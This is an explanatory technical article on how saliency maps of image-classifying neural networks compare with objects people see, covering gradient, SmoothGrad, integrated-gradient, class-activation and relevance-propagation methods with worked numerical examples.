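# How well saliency maps of neural networks match objects and other structure that people see in images

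## What a saliency map is and what it can be compared with

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a number for how much that pixel mattered to a neural network's output. An attribution method computes such a map from a network, an input and a chosen output. Researchers usually draw the map as a heat map over the original image and use it to check what the network relies on. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist reading mammograms. She would probably trust a program's cancer diagnosis if the map highlighted tissue that she herself considers cancerous, and might dismiss the program if the map highlighted something else.

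Her judgement rests on comparing the map with something a person sees in the image. That comparison is about as old as the maps. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed early maps of this kind for deep image classifiers and expected the marked pixels to coincide with the object. *SmoothGrad* (2017) called the match between such maps and the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". A rough match can mean that the map is wrong about what the network uses, or that the map is right and the network uses something other than what people use.

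### Images, networks and gradients

A colour photograph enters a network as a list of numbers, with three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, the list has 150,528 numbers.

The network turns this list into an answer through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. This is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, all the layers together could be replaced by a single layer of weighted sums. In a convolutional network, most neurons take their input from only a small patch, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. These neurons therefore detect the same pattern at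 different positions, each giving a large output when its patch matches the pattern.

During training, an algorithm goes through many labelled images and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors. The labels normally name the object without giving its position, so a classifier that gets the right answer from the background scores as well as one that gets it from the object.

The last layer produces one number per class, called the class score or logit, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan and colleagues preferred to use the scores, since the probability of "rooster" can rise merely because the score for another class falls.

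The derivative of the class score with respect to one input number is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all these rates. One could approximate it by raising a single input by the smallest possible step, running the network again, and repeating this for each of the 150,528 inputs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that one forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to compute the whole gradient. The gradient has three numbers per pixel, but a map needs one. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three magnitudes, which discards the sign, so the map doesn't distinguish pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it. Other methods add the three values.

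### Sensitivity and contribution

Two quantities go by the name of importance, and a model with no layers at all is enough to separate them. Let the score be f = w·x, meaning that each pixel value x is multiplied by its own weight w and the products are added. How much would f change if a pixel changed? By w for every unit of change, so w is the pixel's sensitivity. How much of f did the pixel supply? The product w × x, its contribution. Here are two grey pixels on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

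| | Value x | Sensitivity w | Contribution w × x |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Second pixel | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The score is 30. The second pixel matters twenty times as much as the first when ranked by sensitivity but half as much when ranked by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with an investment example. Their model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the amount put into one investment plus 10 times the amount put into another. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the next dollar should go into the second, even though the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000.

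Unlike sensitivity, contribution as calculated above assumes that zero, or black, means "nothing there". The input chosen to represent "nothing there" is called the baseline input, and it need not be black. Measured against white, the two pixels above contribute 0.1 × (200 − 255) = −5.5 and 2 × (5 − 255) = −500, so the second pixel ranks higher in magnitude, as it does for sensitivity. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) do not consider this a defect as long as researchers state their baseline, since each baseline corresponds to a different question. It still makes comparing a map with an object awkward, because against a black baseline the pixels of a black object contribute nothing in this model, whatever their weights.

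Close to a given image, a deep network's score behaves almost like a linear model with the gradient in place of w, so sensitivity can be measured as it is in a linear model. Contribution is harder to measure because the effective weights change between the baseline and the image. Attribution methods differ largely in how they handle this change.

The distinction decides where a map ought to fall. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, put it as two questions about a car detector: sensitivity concerns "what makes this image more/less a car?", contribution what makes it a car in the first place. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels could uncover more rooster and raise the score, so a sensitivity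 map would mark the flowers. A contribution map marks the red comb and wattle. In a photograph of a volcano, their sensitivity map also lit up plain sky, and they counted this against it because sky is not really a sign of a volcano. Perhaps so, but that is a judgement about volcanoes. A network's score may well react to changes in the sky, and then a map of sensitivity that lights up there is correct. (Samek and Müller had also helped to invent the rival method, relevance propagation, that came out ahead in the paper.)

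A weakness of contribution maps is that they can show the object even when the model has learned nothing, because they are calculated partly from the image itself. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a linear model with random weights. Its gradient map is white noise. Integrated gradients, a contribution method that reduces to w × x for a linear model, produces a noisy copy of the input image, in which a viewer would find the object.

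Papers differ in what they call "attribution". *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses the word only for methods whose values add up to the output, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) still treats sensitivity and attribution as separate kinds of method. Most work on images uses the word for both kinds.

### The structure that people see

"Human-meaningful structure" in practice means something that a person has drawn on the image or that a program can look up. The easiest to make is a bounding box, a rectangle around the object. A mask gives the object's exact pixels. Some comparisons use parts of objects, such as a rooster's comb. Video games also have sprites, small pictures like the ball and paddle in Breakout, which the game's program places on the screen at positions stored in memory.

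Localization is the extent to which a saliency map falls on such an annotated object. A localization score means little unless we know how easily a map could get it by chance. In the PASCAL VOC photographs used in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026), the boxes cover 44.4% of the image on average, so a pixel picked at random falls inside a box nearly half the time. In the same paper's brain scans, the tumour covers about 3% of the image. *READ* (2026), a paper on attribution for video networks, notes that annotated objects also tend to be near the centre of the frame, so a blob in the middle of every frame would score fairly well without using the network.

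### Localization and faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the network used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about networks that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Localization is close to a measured form of plausibility, since the annotation records where a person would look. A map can be faithful, plausible, both or neither.

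| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **On the object** | The network recognises a rooster by its comb, and the map marks the comb. | The network tells huskies from wolves by the snow, and the map marks the animal. |
| **Off the object** | The network tells huskies from wolves by the snow, and the map marks the snow. | The network recognises a tumour by the tumour, and a sign error makes the map mark everything else. |

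*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recounts the well-known snow example. Another example is a source tag printed on photographs of horses. The top right cell is the misleading one, because nothing about the map looks wrong. A method that only traced outlines, as an edge detector does, could fall in this cell whatever the network had learned.

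A low localization score can mean that the saliency method failed or that the network used the object's surroundings, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. A study by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues contains an example of the first and a possible example of the second. One variant of their method takes its weights from a singular vector, whose sign is arbitrary. With the sign as the software returned it, the map's highest pixel lay on the tumour in 0.93% of brain scans. Correcting the sign raised this to 22.24%, so the low score had reflected a real error. Their finished method concentrated on meningiomas 4.20 times as strongly as an even spread over the image would, but on gliomas only 1.73 times, although the two kinds of tumour are of similar size. Meningiomas have sharp margins, whereas gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling there. The researchers suggest,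 but did not establish, that the network used this swelling, which lies outside the tumour mask. If it did, the score penalised a faithful map.

A map that matches objects better does not necessarily reflect more faithfully what the network uses. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained two versions of a tumour classifier on 3,064 brain scans, one in the ordinary way and one with an added incentive for its maps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the incentive, the share of scans in which the map's highest pixel fell inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. Of three measures of faithfulness, all based on removing or restoring parts of the image, one improved (from 0.73 to 0.78), one got worse (from 0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and one stayed at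 0.57. The study used one network design and one random seed, so these small differences are weak evidence. Earlier work had found that the tumour type in this collection can be predicted from parts of the scan that contain no tumour, so a map that highlights the tumour may not show what the classifier used.

Sharper maps can be less faithful to what the network uses, as *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) found. When the researchers masked everything outside the region that one of the sharp maps marked, the network's confidence fell by 97% on average, and they concluded that the network had been using context outside that region.

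### Why nobody has the correct map

For an ordinary trained network, there is no known correct map against which to check a saliency map. An annotator can mark where the rooster is, but which parts of the image the network used as evidence depends on its internal workings. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot provide this information, because if they understood the network well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. Human labels also express what a network should do, while an explanation has to cover its mistakes too.

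Even when every weight in a network is known, the question of which pixel matters most can have more than one answer. In the two-pixel model, either pixel can rank first, depending on whether one measures sensitivity or contribution and, for contribution, on the baseline. Wang and colleagues explain the general problem this way. A network gives one score for the image, but a map needs a value for every pixel, and infinitely many sets of values add up to the same score. Attribution methods choose among these sets by imposing extra requirements. Sarpong and Commey conclude that which of two maps is correct is usually an ill-posed question that comes down to which requirements one prefers.

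Haufe and colleagues go further and doubt that "using" a pixel has a clear meaning. Suppose a model has to predict y from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is unrelated to y and x₁ = y − x₂. The best model is x₁ + x₂, which recovers y exactly. It gives both inputs equal weight, though x₂ alone is useless for predicting y. In a photograph, x₂ might be the depth of shade, visible on a background wall, and x₁ the brightness of an object standing in that shade. A saliency map that marks the wall would accurately reflect the model's calculation, but a person would be wrong to conclude from it that the network recognises the object by the wall.

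In practice, people therefore judge saliency maps by eye. Ancona and colleagues warn that this introduces bias, because viewers favour maps that fit their expectations, possibly over maps that are closer to what the network does. It is also hard to tell whether an odd-looking map comes from a problem with the method or with the network.

Faithfulness is still a meaningful idea. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat it as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given network, task and kind of input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to be this specific. It proves that a large family of contribution methods, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing when someone uses the maps to infer how a network behaves. The paper recommends first choosing a concrete question,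 such as whether the network relies on the snow. Running the network many times on altered inputs can then answer that question better than many of the more elaborate attribution methods.

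## Maps made from gradients, 2013–2017

Most of the gradient methods in common use appeared between 2013 and 2017, usually as a repair to an earlier one. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is enough to show how they differ:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

x₁ and x₂ stand for pixels, h₁ and h₂ for pattern detectors, and y for the class score. For the input x = (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and y is 2.

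### The plain gradient

Both neurons are on, meaning their ReLUs receive positive numbers and leave them unchanged. Near this input, y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so the gradient is (0, 2). Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises both neurons' outputs by 0.1, and the two changes cancel in y.

A computer reaches the same answer by working backwards. It starts with a 1 at y and multiplies by the last layer's weights, which gives signals of 1 at h₁ and −1 at h₂. It then multiplies each signal by that neuron's input weights and adds the results: 1 × (1, 1) + (−1) × (1, −1) = (0, 2).

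Simonyan and colleagues approximated the class score S near an image as S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at that image. The value of their map at row i and column j is the largest absolute gradient across the colour channels, M(i, j) = max_c |w(i, j, c)|. They also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

Taking the magnitude helps because the gradient's sign depends more on the lighting than on the object. In *SmoothGrad*'s example, brightening a dark ball on a bright background lowers the score for "ball", while brightening a bright ball on a dark background raises it.

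### Three ways back through a ReLU

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced another backward pass, the DeconvNet, to show which patterns activate a chosen feature map, the grid of outputs that one pattern detector produces across the image. The DeconvNet sets all other activity in that layer to zero and runs the layers in reverse. To reverse a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, it sends each value back to the position it came from, which it recorded during the forward pass.

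Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure is the same as computing the gradient, except at the ReLUs. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which combines the two ReLU rules. In the table, z is the ReLU's input on the forward pass, and R is the signal arriving from the layer above on the backward pass. A signal that doesn't meet the condition becomes zero.

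| Method | R passes if | At h₁ (z = 3, R = 1) | At h₂ (z = 1, R = −1) | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | 1 | −1 | (0, 2) |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |

The DeconvNet rule ignores z, so in this network it gives (1, 1) for every input, even one that switches h₁ off. In a real network, its picture depends on the image only through the recorded max-pooling positions. Springenberg and colleagues had built a network without max-pooling, and there the DeconvNet produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. Their explanation was that a neuron high in the network responds to many variants of a pattern, so no single picture can represent it unless the method takes the image into account. Guided backpropagation takes the image into account through the condition on z. To compare the methods, they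 added max-pooling after training, which may have put the DeconvNet at a disadvantage. But guided backpropagation also gave the cleaner pictures on a network trained with max-pooling from the start.

The cleaner pictures can be misleading. The map (1, 1) gives half the credit to x₁, which has no influence on y at this input. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that under guided backpropagation, a pixel stands out only if some path from it to the output has every neuron on and every derivative positive. x₁ has such a path through h₁. Its other path, through h₂, would cancel the first, but guided backpropagation drops it because it contains a negative derivative. Wang and colleagues consider this failure to capture negative influence a clear drawback of both methods.

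Guided backpropagation also makes maps for different classes look alike. Suppose the network has a second class score, h₁ − 3h₂. Its gradient is (−2, 4), very different from the first score's (0, 2), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 1) for both. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows the same problem in a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the guided maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical. A guided map can therefore trace an animal clearly without showing why the network chose that animal's class. According to *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), guided backpropagation later failed tests with scrambled weights, which only variants of the gradient and of Grad-CAM passed.

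### Why gradients look like noise

The score of a ReLU network is a linear function of the input, with a constant gradient, as long as the same neurons stay on. When a neuron switches on or off, the gradient jumps. In the example, h₂ switches off when x₁ falls below x₂. Moving the input from (1.01, 1) to (0.99, 1) changes the output only from 2.00 to 1.99, but it changes the gradient from (0, 2) to (1, 1).

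A deep network has a vast number of these switches. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how they affect the gradient. They considered two inputs and assumed that half the neurons in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. The gradient is a sum over the open paths through the network, which are those where every neuron is on. Through L layers, a fraction (1/2)ᴸ of the paths is open for one input and (1/4)ᴸ for both, so the two inputs share only (1/2)ᴸ of their open paths. That is also the correlation between their gradients. With ten layers it is about 0.001, so the gradient at one input gives almost no information about the gradient at another.

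They illustrated this with networks that take a single number as input and have 200 neurons per layer, computing the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. The gradient resembled a random walk with one hidden layer and white noise with 24. Gradients shatter much more slowly in residual networks, which have connections that also carry each layer's input past the layer. For a residual network of 100 layers with the usual normalisation, the theory gives a correlation of 0.7 or 0.1, depending on how strongly the layers are scaled.

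The theorem does not by itself explain why saliency maps are grainy. It covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the shattering. It also describes how gradients differ between inputs, whereas the grain in a map is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one input. The two kinds of variation are probably connected, because a convolutional network applies the same weights to many overlapping patches, and each patch is in effect a separate input.

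*SmoothGrad* gives more direct evidence from an image classifier. It tracks the derivatives for one pixel along a short line between two versions of a photograph that look the same to a person. The derivatives varied widely, even though the classifier was right at every point on the line.

Researchers still disagree about whether the grain means anything. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists two hypotheses, that the scattered pixels really do decide the network's answer and that the grain comes from meaningless local variation. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats the jumps as mostly artifacts of the piecewise-linear network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue instead that the grain reflects how the network computes. They trained otherwise identical networks with ReLUs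 rounded off to different degrees, using ten random seeds on each of four image sets. On average, the gradients contained more fine grain the closer the function was to a true ReLU.

That is good evidence that the grain comes from the network and not from an error in the calculation, but it doesn't show that the grain determines the class. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues filtered the finest detail out of gradients and found that this consistently improved the maps' performance, which would be surprising if the network relied mainly on that detail. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which adopts their filter, attributes the weakness of gradient methods on convolutional networks to pooling layers. I don't think we can name a single cause, since ReLUs and pooling both switch abruptly.

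### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at one image with an average over its surroundings. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient map M for each copy and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

With σ = 0.5 in the example, x₁ falls below x₂ in about 8% of the copies. Those copies have the gradient (1, 1) and the rest have (0, 2), so the average is about (0.08, 1.92).

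VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean. Here it gives about 0.07 for both inputs, because both derivatives change by 1 when h₂ switches off. VarGrad measures how much a derivative varies across the copies, regardless of its size, so the whole map is zero for a linear model.

*SmoothGrad* recommends noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and reports little change beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. These settings were chosen by eye, and one of the two criteria was that the highlights should lie only on the object. A SmoothGrad map that falls on the object is therefore weak evidence that the network used the object.

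The noise level, σ, greatly affects the map. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prove that taking a gradient amplifies the score's rapid fluctuations and that adding noise damps them. Together, the two operations let through a middle band of frequencies, which shifts as σ changes. For a variant that averages squared gradients, they show that two noise levels can produce contradictory maps of the same image, and warn that users may be tempted to pick whichever setting matches their expectations.

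Adding noise also causes problems. If a pixel is already white, half of its noisy values are brighter than white, which no real image contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining grain to these values. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, finds that input noise shifts the marked regions in a convolutional network's map, so a plain average of the maps would smear them.

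### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, to estimate how much the pixel contributes to the output rather than how sensitive the output is to it. In the example, the result is (0 × 2, 2 × 1) = (0, 2). *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero, and reports that multiplying by the input substantially improves the maps.

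Some of that improvement comes from the photograph. If a network's gradient is 0.01 at every pixel, its gradient map is uniform. But if the image shows a bright ball with pixel values of 200 on a dark background of 10, multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives 2 on the ball and 0.1 elsewhere, so the resulting map shows the ball. For a black ball, with pixel values of 0, the product is 0 across the whole ball. In both cases, the map's sharp outline comes from the image.

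### Integrated gradients

Multiplying by the input doesn't help with saturation, where the output has levelled off and the gradient is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though the output depends entirely on it.

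Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and multiplies by the difference between the two:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient of f is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 between the input and the baseline gives a credit of 1, the full change in output.

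In the two-input network, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) runs through the points (2α, α). Both neurons are on along this line, so the gradient is always (0, 2) and integrated gradients gives (2 × 0, 1 × 2) = (0, 2). Gradient times input gives the same map because this network has no biases, so brightening or darkening the whole image by a constant factor never turns a neuron on or off. With biases, the two methods usually differ.

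Integrated gradients have a property called completeness: the credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change. In practice, a sum replaces the integral, and completeness provides a way to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of that difference. Completeness fixes only the total, though, and in the example the (1, 1) from guided backpropagation also adds up to 2.

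Sundararajan and colleagues relied on such properties because they found no test, including localization, that could separate the method's errors from the network's. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, their map also marked the leaf, but the network may well have used the leaf.

Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that use a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients always treat interchangeable inputs equally. Methods that average over several paths can do so too. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give all the credit to x₁, while averaging over the two orders of switching on the inputs gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey likewise point out that each uniqueness proof fixes the class of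 methods and the path in advance.

### The choice of baseline

Black pixels also get no credit from a black baseline with this method, since the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero. In the example network, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1), which matches x₂, makes x₁ rise from 0 to 2 along the path while x₂ stays at 1. On the first half of the path, h₂ is off and y rises with x₁, and on the second half both neurons are on and x₁ has no effect. The average derivative for x₁ is 0.5, which is multiplied by the difference of 2 to give the map (1, 0). The change of baseline moves all the credit from x₂ to x₁, though the network and the input are the same.

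Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has no signal and a score near zero. They say that a black image and an image of pure noise both qualify, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

Black often has a meaning in medical images. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) discuss recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where low values can mean that the normal wave of contraction is missing. A zero baseline then removes credit from the diseased region. They propose a baseline that is a healthy version of the same image, made by a generative model, and compare baselines on three kinds of image. The table gives the share of each map's total that fell outside the diseased region marked in the data, so lower means a better match.

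| Baseline | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred image | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Healthy version (diffusion model) | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Healthy version (variational autoencoder) | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Switching the baseline for integrated gradients from black to white raised the localization score on brain scans from 65% to 84%, with no change to the classifier. Part of the reason may be that these scans have a large black background, which gets exactly zero attribution when the baseline is black. A localization score for integrated gradients therefore depends partly on the choice of baseline.

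The healthy baselines did best overall, but they have a built-in advantage. A perfect healthy version would differ from the scan only in the diseased region, so the map would highlight only that region whatever the classifier had learned, as long as the classifier responded to the change at all. The generated versions were far from perfect. In brain scans, about 90% of the raw difference between the scan and its healthy version lay outside the tumour. Combining the difference with the gradients reduced that share to about 60%, so the classifier did contribute to the match.

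Geiger and colleagues also kept only the credit assigned to pixels inside the diseased region and removed pixels in order of that credit. If the network relied on the region, its confidence should have fallen quickly, but it did not fall quickly on any of the three image sets. The researchers could not tell whether the classifier was using information outside the region or whether the damage to the images had made its output unreliable.

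### Class activation maps

Another family of methods gives up on single pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end in global average pooling, a step that reduces each feature map of the last convolutional layer to one number. If Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in cell (i, j) and wₖ is its weight for the class, then, leaving out a constant factor, the score is

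S = Σₖ wₖ Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)]

The expression in square brackets is the map. The values in its cells add up to the score, much as the credits assigned to pixels do in integrated gradients. Zhou and colleagues preferred average pooling to max-pooling here because the network can raise the average by detecting more of the parts that identify an object, whereas the maximum depends only on the strongest response.

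Most networks of the time did not have this structure. Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers and retrain, which in most cases cost 1 to 2 percentage points of classification accuracy, and the resulting map explains the altered network. Grad-CAM removes this restriction by calculating the weights from gradients:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), and the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Z is the number of cells. On a network built for CAM, this gives the CAM map, apart from a constant factor and the final ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only evidence in favour of the class. They noted that without it the maps sometimes spread to other objects and localized worse, so the match with objects was already a consideration in the design.

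Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, reported that Grad-CAM often misses some of the objects when an image contains several of one class, or covers only part of a single object. They explain this with a grid of 80 cells in which three feature maps respond to regions of 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest region comes out 7.5 times fainter than the largest. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients instead:

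wₖ = Σᵢⱼ aₖ(i, j) × ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j))

In the example, setting each a to 1 divided by the number of responding cells makes all three regions equally bright. For real networks, a is derived from the second and third derivatives of the score. The example depends on the gradient being zero wherever the pattern is absent. In a network with global average pooling, the gradient is the same in every cell, so this kind of fading can't occur.

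All these maps are smooth blobs because of their low resolution, which has little to do with the network's evidence. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a Grad-CAM map has the resolution of the layer it comes from, and that software then enlarges it to the size of the image. The last layer is often a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The enlargement fills in the values between cell centres gradually, so even the sharpest possible edge in the map is about 32 pixels wide, which is too blurred to follow the outline of a rooster's comb.

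As an extreme case, suppose h₁ and h₂ in the example are feature maps with one cell each. Grad-CAM gives them the weights 1 and −1, and the map is ReLU(3 − 1) = 2. Enlarged to the two pixels, the map becomes (2, 2), which does not show that only x₂ affects the output.

A finer grid helps to some extent. Zhou and colleagues found that their networks located objects better when the last grid was larger, and blamed the 7 by 7 grid of GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier, for its poor localization. Using an earlier layer also gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps then distinguish classes less well. (On vision transformers, the grid of image patches takes the place of the feature map.)

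Selvaraju and colleagues got fine detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows the stripes of the tiger cat and leaves out the dog. Grad-CAM selects the region, but the stripes come from guided backpropagation, which produces almost the same map for "boxer" as for "tiger cat".

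## Maps made by propagating relevance, 2015–2020

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the pixels. It splits the score among the neurons that feed the output, splits each neuron's portion among the neurons below it, and continues down to the image. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and called the portions relevance. Relevance is positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it.

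They defined LRP by a requirement and left the formula open. Relevance must add up to the same total, the output, at every layer:

f(x) = … = Σₖ Rₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = … = Σₚ Rₚ

Here f(x) is the class score, Rₖ and Rⱼ are the relevances of neurons in two neighbouring layers, and Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p. This requirement is called conservation.

### Two ways to split the same score

The simplest rule, LRP-0, splits a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If neuron j has the output aⱼ and feeds neuron k through the weight wⱼₖ, its contribution is zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ, and the rule is

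Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) Rₖ

where i runs over all the inputs of neuron k.

In the example network from the previous section, the input is (2, 1) and the score is y = h₁ − h₂ = 3 − 1 = 2. The contributions to y are 3 and −1, so h₁ gets a relevance of 3 and h₂ a relevance of −1. Since h₁ = x₁ + x₂, its relevance is split into 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The contributions to h₂ = x₁ − x₂ are 2 and −1, so its relevance of −1 is split into −2 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. The relevance for x₂ is positive because x₂ lowers h₂, which is subtracted from the class score. Adding up the relevances for each input gives the map (0, 2).

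Another rule, z⁺, ignores negative contributions. All of the score then goes to h₁, which splits it two to one, giving the map (1.33, 0.67). Both maps add up to 2, but the first gives x₁ nothing and the second gives it most of the score. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes two cruder rules that also satisfy conservation, one that spreads the score evenly over the image and one that puts all of it on the first pixel of every image.

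In practice even the total relevance is approximate, because some of it goes to the biases. In the version by Bach and colleagues, a neuron that gets 2 and 1 from its inputs and 3 from its bias passes only half of its relevance back to those inputs.

### The rules

The table gives the fraction of Rₖ that each rule sends to input j. A superscript plus or minus keeps only the positive or negative part of a number. The last three rules are for the first layer, where x is the pixel value, n is the number of inputs to the neuron, and l and h are the lowest and highest values a pixel can take. Maps made with these three rules use the z⁺ rule in the layer above.

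| Rule | Fraction sent to input j | Map in the example |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ | (0, 2) |
| LRP-ε | zⱼₖ / (Σᵢ zᵢₖ + ε·sign(Σᵢ zᵢₖ)) | (0.33, 0.83) for ε = 1 |
| LRP-αβ | α z⁺ⱼₖ / Σᵢ z⁺ᵢₖ − β z⁻ⱼₖ / Σᵢ z⁻ᵢₖ, with α − β = 1 | (−1.33, 3.33) for α = 2, β = 1 |
| z⁺ (α = 1, β = 0) | z⁺ⱼₖ / Σᵢ z⁺ᵢₖ | (1.33, 0.67) |
| LRP-γ | aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γw⁺ⱼₖ) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γw⁺ᵢₖ) | (1.07, 0.93) for γ = 1 |
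| w² | wⱼₖ² / Σᵢ wᵢₖ² | (1, 1) |
| Flat | 1/n | (1, 1) |
| Bounded-pixel (zᴮ) | (xⱼwⱼₖ − lw⁺ⱼₖ − hw⁻ⱼₖ) / Σᵢ (xᵢwᵢₖ − lw⁺ᵢₖ − hw⁻ᵢₖ) | (1.14, 0.86) for pixels from −2 to 2 |

LRP-ε reduces the large factors that LRP-0 produces when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 100 and −99, they add up to 1, and LRP-0 multiplies the neuron's relevance by 100 for one input and by −99 for the other. Setting ε to 1 halves both factors. LRP-ε also loses some relevance, mostly at neurons with weak or contradictory inputs. In the example with h₁ and h₂, the first passes on three quarters of its relevance and the second half, so the map adds up to 1.17 instead of 2. Maps become sparser as ε grows.

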